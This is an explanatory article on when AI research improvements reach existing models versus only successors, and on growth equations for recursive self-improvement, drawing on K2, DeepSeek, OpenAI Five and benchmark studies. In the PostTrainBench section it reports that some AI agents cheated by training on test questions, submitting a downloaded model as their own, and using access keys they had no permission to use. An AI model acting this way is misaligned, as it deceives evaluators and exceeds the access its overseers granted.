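# When improvements in AI research take effect: during training or only in the next model

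## What is the difference between improving a model during training and improving only the next one?

Some improvements in AI research change a model that a developer is already training or using, while others take effect only once the developer trains a new model with them, which for the largest systems takes months. This difference matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part of the research that leads to better AI systems. A discovery that strengthens the systems doing research today makes the next discovery come sooner, but one that requires a new model doesn't speed up research until that model is ready.

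### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training is the process of setting those numbers. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, publish few details about them, but a few open projects document the whole process. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released the data, code and training logs of six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

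Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. It starts from untrained weights and adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text. Mid-training then continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, such as long documents and records of AI agents using tools. During this stage, the length of text the model could take in at once grew from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. The term "mid-training" is recent. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) noted that it had no standard definition and used it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and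 colleagues, 2026) says that frontier models now include such a stage.

Post-training improves the model at particular kinds of work. The K2 Team trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each for a different field, such as search or scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team merged the five copies into one model, which took a few minutes, and then trained that model on about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. All of this took 13.3 days of running time. During deployment, which comes next, the developer makes the model cheaper to run, tests its safety and puts it into use. Running a finished model is called inference.

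### What a training run fixes at the start

Because pretraining costs so much, developers settle its main choices beforehand on small models. The K2 Team had planned to feed its largest model about 67 million tokens between one adjustment of the weights and the next. Trials on three small models gave a lower training error with roughly half that amount, so the full run used 34 million. (On text held back from training the gain was much smaller, and in one of the three trials it went slightly the other way. Small trials are an imperfect guide.)

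Some choices are hard to change once training has begun. The model has 61 layers, most of them with 192 specialised sub-networks, and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Its weights work only in that arrangement, so a developer who thinks of a better one halfway through training will usually have to start another model, though some techniques partly avoid this.

A developer can change other parts of the recipe midway through a run. After 7.05 trillion tokens, the K2 Team switched to a different mixture of data, with more web text and less raw source code. The team kept the weights, the architecture and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights), but discarded the optimiser's accumulated state and brought the size of the adjustments back up over 1,000 steps. The prediction error averaged 0.88 just before the switch and 1.10 just after, but the two figures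 come from different text, so they don't show how much the model gained from the switch.

A change made during training affects only the training that remains. The model had already trained on 7.05 trillion tokens with the old data mixture, so a better mixture could improve only what it learned from the rest of training.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency (A) as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, a model needs half as much computation to reach the same level.

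One way to measure gains in efficiency is by how much computation it takes to match GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). Other estimates they collect range from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Over three years, threefold growth multiplies efficiency by 27 and tenfold growth by 1,000. The estimates differ partly because they count different things and partly because data on the computation behind models released after 2024 are scarce.

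Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency of the method. If a method is twice as efficient, a run of the same size has twice the effective compute. This is a simplification because it assumes that a better method helps equally at every size. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models.

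On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points (own arithmetic) to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many tests. The gain is about the same for weak and strong models, so twice the effective compute does not mean twice the skill.

### How AI research feeds back into AI progress

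More efficient methods produce more capable models, and once AI systems do research, those models find further methods faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

The loop already operates to some degree. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured these shares itself, and they don't show how much AI sped up the work.

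The best available estimate of the loop's strength is rough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They estimate that the loop would need about 15% per point to keep accelerating without more people or chips. By these estimates, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it has been getting stronger.

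The feedback delay (τ) is the time between finding an improvement and having a better AI system working on research because of it. Chan and colleagues list slow processes among the things that could hold back an acceleration, particularly training runs, which can take three months or more.

The delay varies with the kind of improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI could make the next model's pretraining more efficient, fine-tune its own weights, or rewrite its harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. Better pretraining takes months to lead to better research, while a change to the harness can take seconds. However, Ord expects gains from harness changes to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead models a single delay,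 after which the improvement appears as capability in a tested successor.

### Three assumptions about when an improvement counts

Forecasters simplify all this by assuming one of three things.

An **immediate improvement** raises the performance of the whole existing system at once. Effective compute is calculated as if the developer had used the new method from the first day of training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, used this assumption in one of its two simulations. The note describes it as suitable for improvements such as better prompts and cheaper inference. The assumption is unrealistic for a new pretraining method, because repeating the earlier training would take more compute.

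An **online improvement** takes effect within a training run. It makes the remaining training more effective but doesn't change the effect of past training. Forethought's other simulation starts with a model that took 100 days to train, which the developer keeps training while research continues. After 60 days, each new unit of computation is as effective as four of the original ones, but the model's total effective compute has grown by only 60% because the first 100 days still make up most of it. Gains come quickly only once the new training outweighs the old.

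A **successor-only improvement** has no effect until the developer trains a new model with it. Forethought mentions that Ege Erdil made a version of its simulation that assumes this, with every new model trained from scratch.

An improvement is "online" here if the developer finds a better way to train a model and switches to it while the training run is still going. The term doesn't refer to the internet or to a deployed model learning from its users. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers systems that do learn in use, updating their memory, their skills or even their parameters while they work. Such learning ordinarily takes in new material under a fixed rule, whereas an online improvement changes the rule itself.

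### One discovery under each assumption

An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumptions differ. A developer plans a 100-day training run on a fixed set of chips. The method in use on the first day adds 1 unit of effective compute a day. On day 50, when the run has accumulated 50 units, researchers find a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency.

If the improvement is immediate, the 50 units count as 100 from that moment, and each of the remaining 50 days adds 2 more, so the model reaches 200 on day 100. If the improvement is online, the 50 units remain 50 and the second half of the run adds 100, so the model reaches 150. If it is successor-only, the run continues with the old method and ends at 100. The developer starts a successor with the new method on day 100, and at 2 units a day that model reaches 200 on day 200.

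| Day | Immediate | Online | Successor-only: first model | Successor-only: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, just after the discovery | 100 | 50 | 50 | not started |
| 75 | 150 | 100 | 75 | not started |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 200 |

The table covers a single discovery and leaves out any further training in the first two cases. The successor does not match the old model until day 150, so the discovery gives the developer no better model for the first 100 days.

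The online result depends heavily on when the discovery is made. A discovery on day *d* that multiplies efficiency by *m* brings the run's total to *d* + *m*(100 − *d*) units. A doubling found on day 10 gives 190 units, which is close to the immediate case. A doubling found on day 90 gives only 110, so most of its benefit comes in the next model.

The successor-only result depends on the developer finishing the old run rather than abandoning it on day 50 and restarting at once. A restarted run would have 100 units on day 100, the same as the old run would have had, and 200 on day 150. The totals match on day 100 only because the gain is a doubling and comes halfway through. With a gain of 20%, the restarted run would have only 60 units on day 100.

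These units are an imperfect measure of research ability. At about 4.5 index points per doubling, the 200-unit model is clearly more capable than the 100-unit one, but not twice as capable. A model also does no research while it is being pretrained, so the online case speeds up research during the run only if the developer repeatedly post-trains copies of the unfinished model and puts them to work. Forethought assumes something like this, because in its simulation the productivity of the AI workforce rises in step with total effective compute.

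### Why the choice matters more when AI does the research

While people do the research, waiting for a successor delays the better model but has little other effect. Researchers who find a doubling every 50 days keep that pace under all three assumptions, whichever model is in service. Once AI systems do the research, the wait becomes part of the loop and delays later discoveries too. In the example, an immediate improvement means a stronger researcher starts on the next problem on day 50. If the improvement applies only to the successor, a system built with the old method works on that problem until day 200, and whatever the successor then discovers has to wait for its own successor. Ord compares the effect to compound interest, which grows faster the more often the bank adds it, and argues that the frequency matters far more when growth is itself speeding up. Burtsev reaches the related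 result that, with a fixed delay, faster research can speed up the loop only to a certain point, beyond which the developer has to shorten the delay.

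## Which improvements can be applied to a model that already exists?

An existing model consists of weights and the software that runs them, and how easily an improvement can be applied depends on which of the two has to change. A developer can replace software in a day. A better training method helps only if the model is trained further, and a new architecture may not work with the old weights. The table orders the main kinds of improvement from easiest to hardest to apply (own classification).

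| Kind of improvement | What changes | How it reaches an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels, better use of hardware | The speed of the same calculations | At once when the model runs; for the rest of the run when it trains |
| Prompts, tools, surrounding software | What goes into the model and what happens to its answers | At once |
| Post-training methods | The weights, in a short last stage | After repeating that stage |
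| Data mixture, optimiser, learning rate | How the weights change from now on | Only through further training |
| Architecture, tokenizer, size | The arrangement in which the weights work | Through conversion and further training, or not at all |

### Faster kernels and better use of hardware

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A faster kernel gives the same result in less time, apart from small rounding differences, so the model can use it without any change to its weights.

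*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, automatically searches for better programs. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model proposes changes, the system compiles and scores each new version, and the best correct versions go into a database from which the next round starts. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini, the company's language model, 23% faster on average, and that this shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The reduction in training time was much smaller than the kernel speedup because the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time (own arithmetic).

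A faster kernel immediately lets the same chips run more copies of a model already in use. It can also speed up a training run in progress, but only the part that remains. If training overall became twice as fast on day 50 of a 100-day run, the run would end on day 75.

Gains from faster kernels don't always show up in measures of algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the arithmetic operations a model needs to reach a given level of performance. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, saves time and energy without changing that number, so it adds nothing to the paper's total. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a kernel can't be sped up further once it runs as fast as the hardware allows.

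### Prompts, tools and the software around the model

Developers can often get better work from an existing model by changing the text it receives, giving it tools or combining several of its answers. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) surveys systems that improve themselves in this way. Some rewrite their own instructions, some store lessons from earlier tasks, and some edit the program that calls the model. Many of these systems never change the model's weights.

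In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much such methods help. They took a model's score with an enhancement, estimated how much training computation a model without it would need to reach the same score, and divided that by the computation actually used. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training computation would have. They used other researchers' published results and ran no experiments themselves.

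| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
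| An agent program that plans and retries | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Scoring 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The gains are large relative to the cost of developing the methods, but most of them apply to only one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and couldn't tell how large the combined gain would be. The last column matters for AI research too, because on a fixed stock of chips, a developer using a method that needs ten times as much compute per answer gets only a tenth as many answers.

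The models in that survey also date from before developers began to train models to reason at length. Current reasoning models already work step by step, so asking them to do so helps little. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, again at a much higher cost per answer. So a gain that first came from a prompt can later be trained into the weights, and prompting can't then add it again. That fits Ord's expectation that improvements to the harness will run out if the underlying model stays the same.

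### Post-training methods

Developers save a model's weights at the end of pretraining. When they find a better post-training method, they can apply it to those weights without repeating pretraining. Post-training took 13.3 days for the largest K2 model.

Post-training has grown as a share of training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, or about 0.2% (own arithmetic). A year later, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. As post-training grows, improvements to its methods can affect more of the final model, but repeating it also takes longer.

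*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work on their own. In each run, an agent got a small pretrained model, one target test, a single H100 chip and ten hours. It received no code or training data, but it could search the web, choose any method and try as often as time allowed. It wasn't allowed to train on the test questions or hand in a different model. Each agent was tested on all 28 combinations of four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests.

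In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to write Python functions. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after nearly six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the fees for using Claude were less than five dollars.

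Across all combinations, the models averaged 7.5% before the agents trained them. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions reached 51.1%. Comparing with 7.5% overstates the benefit of the agents' training, because pretrained models often fail such tests by not answering in the required format. The same models scored 18.1% when the prompt contained a few solved examples, so ten hours of training added about five points over a better prompt.

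Results also varied widely around the average. On function calling, where a model has to write an exact command for a piece of software, the Opus 4.6 agent raised the score from 1.5% to 76%. No agent got above 5% on competition mathematics. Agents beat the official version in three cases. In the clearest one, a Gemma model trained by an agent reached 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own release. Google had trained its version for general use, while the agent only had to improve the score on one test.

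Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model in place of their own, or generating training data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use. Scores also depended on the software that ran the agent. With the same weights, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own command-line program and 7.7% in an open-source one.

Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. This closed about 79% of the gap, while Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four models (own arithmetic; the two figures cover different sets of models). Other groups have tried to give the agents better working methods. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one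 system that keeps a branching record of the data an agent has tried and another that makes the agent follow fixed steps for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself produces large numbers of post-training tasks, which developers can use to train post-training skill into an agent's weights.

Chan and colleagues mention that repeatedly post-training the same model might be a way around long training runs, but they add that nobody knows how far this can go. *PostTrainBench* doesn't show how far, because its models are small and each run has a single narrow target.

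### Data, optimiser and learning rate

Changes to the training data, optimiser or learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) usually don't alter the architecture, so a developer can apply them in the middle of a run, which makes them online improvements in the strict sense.

Changing a model partway through training disrupts Adam, the most common optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of past adjustments and uses them to scale the next ones, and those averages no longer fit after the model changes. OpenAI had this problem with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for several hours after each change in the model's shape, so that the averages could settle before training resumed.

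Chi and colleagues think improvements to the training method matter most for recursive self-improvement. They argue that hardware limits improvements to kernels and the finite stock of human text limits improvements to data, while a better training algorithm makes every later run more productive. Their examples are Adam, layer normalisation, DPO and GRPO. Adam is an optimiser, and DPO and GRPO are post-training methods, so a developer could have applied any of these three to an existing model. Only layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is part of the architecture (own classification).

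Their benchmark measures whether AI agents can find such improvements. Each of ten tasks gives an agent a working research project and four hours on one chip to improve the project's training algorithm. The agent submits only code, which then runs from a clean start for up to 12 hours. The agent never sees the test that determines its score. The project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.0.

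The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them scored below 0.1, meaning they left the project worse than before. Of the 263 attempts that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like the length of training without changing how the model learns, and these averaged 0.126. The 122 that did change how the model learns averaged 0.226. The agent passes on code but no weights, so the test resembles an improvement that only the next model can use. However, most of the tasks start with a pretrained model, so a better algorithm for them would also help a developer who wanted to keep an existing base model.

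### Architecture, tokenizer and size

If a developer adds new weights with random values to a trained network, the noise spreads through it and spoils what it had learned. Developers can avoid this by adding parts that have no effect at first.

In 2016, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced Net2Net, a method for enlarging a trained network without changing its output, and the OpenAI Five team built on the same idea. Suppose one layer turns an input *x* into *y* = *W*₁*x* + *B*₁ and the next turns *y* into *z* = *W*₂*y* + *B*₂. To make *y* longer, the developer gives the new rows of *W*₁ and *B*₁ random values and sets the new columns of *W*₂ to zero. The second layer multiplies the new entries of *y* by zero, so *z* stays the same. Further training then changes the zeros wherever the extra entries help.

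Enlarging a trained model doesn't always preserve its behavior exactly. The core of OpenAI Five was an LSTM, a network that feeds its own output back in at the next step, and the team wanted to widen it from 2,048 to 4,096 units. Setting the new parameters to zero would have kept all the new units identical throughout training, and random values of ordinary size would have disturbed the old units. The team used small random values, choosing the largest that didn't noticeably reduce the system's skill. The model grew from about 44 million to 157 million parameters without a restart of training.

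Sparse upcycling, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, applies a similar idea to language models. It turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of many specialised sub-networks. The developer creates the experts by copying one trained block several times, and further training makes them differ.

In a more recent and much larger case, DeepSeek converted a finished model to sparse attention. A language model's attention relates each token to the earlier ones. Ordinary attention uses all the earlier tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small added component called the indexer scores the earlier tokens, and attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores.

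The developers converted the model in two stages. They first froze everything except the indexer, which they trained for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens the existing attention weighted most heavily. Then they turned on the selection and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The two stages together used about 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 (own arithmetic). Post-training followed as usual.

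DeepSeek-AI found no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous version. Human users rated the two versions nearly the same, and the converted model scored four points higher on one outside test of long texts. At the end of a 128,000-token text, the main attention step now covers about one in 64 earlier tokens (own arithmetic), although the indexer still scans them all. The gain is that the model is cheaper to run on long texts. This is a change of architecture, but for AI research it works like a gain in inference efficiency that takes a moderate amount of training to add.

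A new tokenizer is harder to add to an existing model. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the model has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary changes, those rows no longer correspond to the same pieces of text, and the deeper layers receive text split in ways they weren't trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better tokenizers give about a 1.7-fold gain but consider the figure highly uncertain, so there may be little reason to replace the tokenizer in an existing model.

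The ratio of a model's size to the amount of its training text can be partly corrected after the model has been trained. Many developers are thought to have followed a 2020 rule that made models too large for their data, until the Chinchilla rule of 2022 recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. A model that is too large can be trained on more text to bring it closer to the right balance, but the computation already used on the wrong balance can't be recovered.

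### What patching costs

OpenAI Five is still the best-documented case of a model that developers kept changing during training. During the run, which lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, the team made over twenty major changes, which they called surgery, to the network, its inputs and the actions it could take. Some were the team's own improvements, and others followed from new versions of the game. One new version arrived eight days before the system beat the world champions, too late to train a new model for it.

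Afterwards the team trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, the network and the settings. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, about a fifth of the 770 used for the original (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second). Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

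Surgery was still useful, because without the ten months of changes the team wouldn't have known what the final method was. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of the twenty changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they call this a naive comparison, since in practice they would have made fewer changes. With surgery, the team also always had a strong player on which to test new features. Some features mattered only at a high level of play, and a new model would have needed weeks of training before the team could tell whether they helped.

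Berner and colleagues report that the patched model levelled off at a lower skill than the new model, Rerun, reached. Under the online assumption, a restarted run could never overtake a patched run given the same amount of further training, because the patched run keeps everything from its earlier training and adds new training at the full rate. But the comparison isn't clean enough to refute the assumption, because the last surgery on the team's list came 17 days before the patched run ended, while Rerun had two months with the final settings.

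Patching also made training less stable. When the team first let the model control buyback, a game action previously handled by a fixed script, the model used it badly. The rest of its strategy then began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks, and its overall skill dropped. After that, the team introduced new features in a small share of games and slowly raised the share to 100%. If skill fell along the way, they went back and tried again more slowly. Some surgeries failed, and the team had to undo them.

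Surgery could add inputs but not easily remove them, so the model kept receiving obsolete ones, which the team set to constant values. The model also trained against its own earlier versions, so the team had to convert all of them after every surgery. A badly converted version would have played worse for the rest of the run.

It is unclear how far these costs apply to language models. OpenAI Five was tiny by current standards and learned by playing a game whose rules kept changing. The DeepSeek conversion went smoothly, but it was a single change that the developers had planned. In post-training, DeepSeek-AI combined reasoning, agent work and human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning because training on them one after another often makes a model forget what it learned earlier. A model that receives twenty improvements in a row could also forget earlier training.

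### How much of past progress could an existing model have received?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. They also trained LSTMs and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, at several sizes and found that the gap between the two widened as the models grew. Extrapolating their results to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings.

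| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Share of the doublings | Could an existing model have received it? (own classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% | No |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% | Partly, through more training |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6 | 12% | Mostly, through more training or conversion |

The first row comes from a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer. There is no known way to convert an LSTM's weights into a Transformer that behaves the same, so getting this gain required training a new model. The last row contains many small changes, such as better optimisers and activation functions, most of which gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied. Together, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the Transformer,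 made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

By this count, between 12% and 28% of the doublings could have been applied to an existing model, depending on how much of the second row is included (own arithmetic). Even those would have been online improvements rather than immediate ones.

An earlier estimate by other researchers put the total improvement at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues can't explain. If all of that factor came from better data, which a developer can switch to during a training run, the upper estimate of the share that can be applied to an existing model would rise to about 41%.

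The share of progress that can be applied to an existing model depends even more on the period. Without the move to Transformers, 3.3 doublings remain, and developers could have applied between 42% and all of them to an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms comes in rare jumps separated by long stretches of small refinements. A developer could add much of the progress made during those stretches to an existing model, but nearly all of the progress from a jump requires training a new one.

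The study also leaves out everything after pretraining. Reasoning models brought an estimated tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, which is as much as all the pretraining gains since the Transformer in the table combined. Developers get this gain by further training a model that is already pretrained. Including it would raise the range from 12–28% to about 31–44% (own arithmetic).

All these percentages are rough, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the multiplier for Transformers depends heavily on how the results extend to models thousands of times larger. The percentages are also shares of efficiency gains, whereas the transferable share (φ) concerns the feedback from better AI to faster research, so φ could be higher or lower than these figures.

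### What an old model can pass to a new one

When a developer can't carry over an old model's weights to a new model, they can still train the new model to reproduce the old one's answers, which is called distillation. The training data can be ordinary text, so the two models don't need to share an architecture or a tokenizer.

Davidson and colleagues' survey includes a small model that learned from detailed explanations written by a larger one. On a range of tests, this improved the small model about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, while using about 2.5% as much computation as the original training. DeepSeek-AI used the same approach within a single generation. Its developers started from one pretrained model and used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of several fields, including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists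 then generated training data for the final model, which performed slightly worse than they did until further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

Practice environments, task prompts, code and settings can also be reused for a later model. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 built over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts that they can use again for its successor. Rerun was trained without OpenAI Five's weights, but it used the code and settings that the team had arrived at during OpenAI Five's longer training run.

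In the earlier example, the successor starts on day 100, matches the old model on day 150 and reaches 200 units on day 200. Suppose that lessons from the old model halve the training needed to match it. The successor then matches it on day 125 and reaches 200 units on day 175 (own arithmetic with an invented figure). The lessons save 25 days up to that match and none afterwards, because the old model then has no better answers to copy.

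Whether generated data can make a successor more capable than its teacher depends on whether something checks the answers. Chi and colleagues argue that synthetic text mostly repeats what the model that wrote it already contains, which is a fair objection to unchecked text. In another case from Davidson and colleagues' survey, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the model trained only on the ones that worked. The check added information the model didn't have, namely which of its answers were right. Such checks are easy to build for code and much of mathematics, but much harder for questions such as which research idea deserves a month of computation.

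## How fast does AI improve itself if improvements reach the existing model?

If every improvement immediately strengthens the AI systems doing the research, there is no feedback delay. The pace of progress then depends on how much more a larger or better research workforce discovers and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Most published forecasts describe both with a version of the same equation.

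### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe economic growth. For AI research it reads:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of increase, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how output changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If λ is 0.6, they partly duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number raises output by only about 50%. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

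While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. Ord sets out what changes when AI does all of it. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power available for research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI that runs on it. With a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c now includes the chips. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β).

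If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. The acceleration is stronger when the difference λ−β is larger. The growth rate doubles when A^(λ−β) doubles, which takes N = 1/(λ−β) doublings of A. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, for example, r is 1.5 and N is 3, so efficiency has to grow eightfold before the growth rate doubles.

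Knowing r is therefore not enough to work out the pace. If r is 1.5 but λ is 0.3 instead of 1, N is 10 instead of 3 (own arithmetic). Two forecasters can agree that progress will accelerate, and even agree on r, and still disagree by a factor of three about how long it takes. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. It exceeds 1 in the same cases as the r used here, but the numbers differ.)

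### How long until the model reaches infinity

When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. To find its length, divide each small gain in A by the speed at which A is rising at that point, and add up the results from the present level to infinity. Ord gives this sum for any growth equation. For the equation above, it comes to N divided by the current growth rate. If D is the time in which efficiency would double at the current growth rate, then

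time to infinity = N · D / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 · N · D

With N = 3 and D = 30 days, that is 130 days. The table follows this example (own arithmetic).

| Day | Growth in efficiency since day 0 | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 days |
| 65 | 8-fold | 15 days |
| 97 | 64-fold | 7.5 days |
| 117 | 1,000-fold | 3 days |
| 126 | 27,000-fold | 1 day |
| 130 | infinite | 0 |

The pace takes half of the time to double and 90% of it to reach ten times its starting level, for any N and D.

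Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite. Ord compares the result to infinities in physics, which show that something missing from the equations must take over before that point. Efficiency probably has an upper limit, and growth would level off as efficiency approached it. Chan and colleagues add that some problems must be solved one after another and that chip speed is limited. They also note that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than doubling every month.

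The assumption that improvements take effect immediately fails earlier than that. The K2 Team needed 13.3 days just to post-train its largest model. In the example, the doubling time drops below 13.3 days on about day 72, when efficiency has grown about 11-fold. From then on, a developer that took as long as the K2 Team would finish post-training with methods less than half as efficient as the newest ones.

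Whether efficiency reaches infinity by a finite date also depends on the exact form of the equation. Ord shows that if dA/dt is proportional to A · log A, growth still accelerates without end, but efficiency stays finite at every date. In that case N rises, because each doubling of the pace takes twice as many doublings of efficiency as the one before. The two equations would be hard to distinguish with only a few years of data. The number of months to infinity is still convenient for comparing forecasts that use the same equation, but it shouldn't be read as a predicted date.

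### Forecasts that assume immediate improvement

In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, efficiency builds up over time, but capability depends only on current efficiency and training compute, so a better method immediately produces a better AI model. However, they describe the loop as running from one generation of AI models to the next.

Their condition for acceleration is the one above in different notation. Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by more than 1%. Part of this effect is direct, because past progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find, and part comes through more capable AI. In the notation used here, the direct effect is 1−β and the effect through AI is λ, so their sum exceeds 1, and progress accelerates, exactly when λ exceeds β (own arithmetic).

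The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, also works this way. It multiplies training compute by current software efficiency to get effective compute, so a new method counts for a frontier model's entire training as soon as someone finds it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens once AI has taken over all the research at one company. AI labour rises in proportion to the current quality of the software, with no delay. The simulation adds three assumptions to the basic equation. Experiments need compute as well as labour, and the compute doesn't grow. When AI takes over, progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. The value of r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls steadily to zero as the software approaches a ceiling, so software quality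 never becomes infinite.

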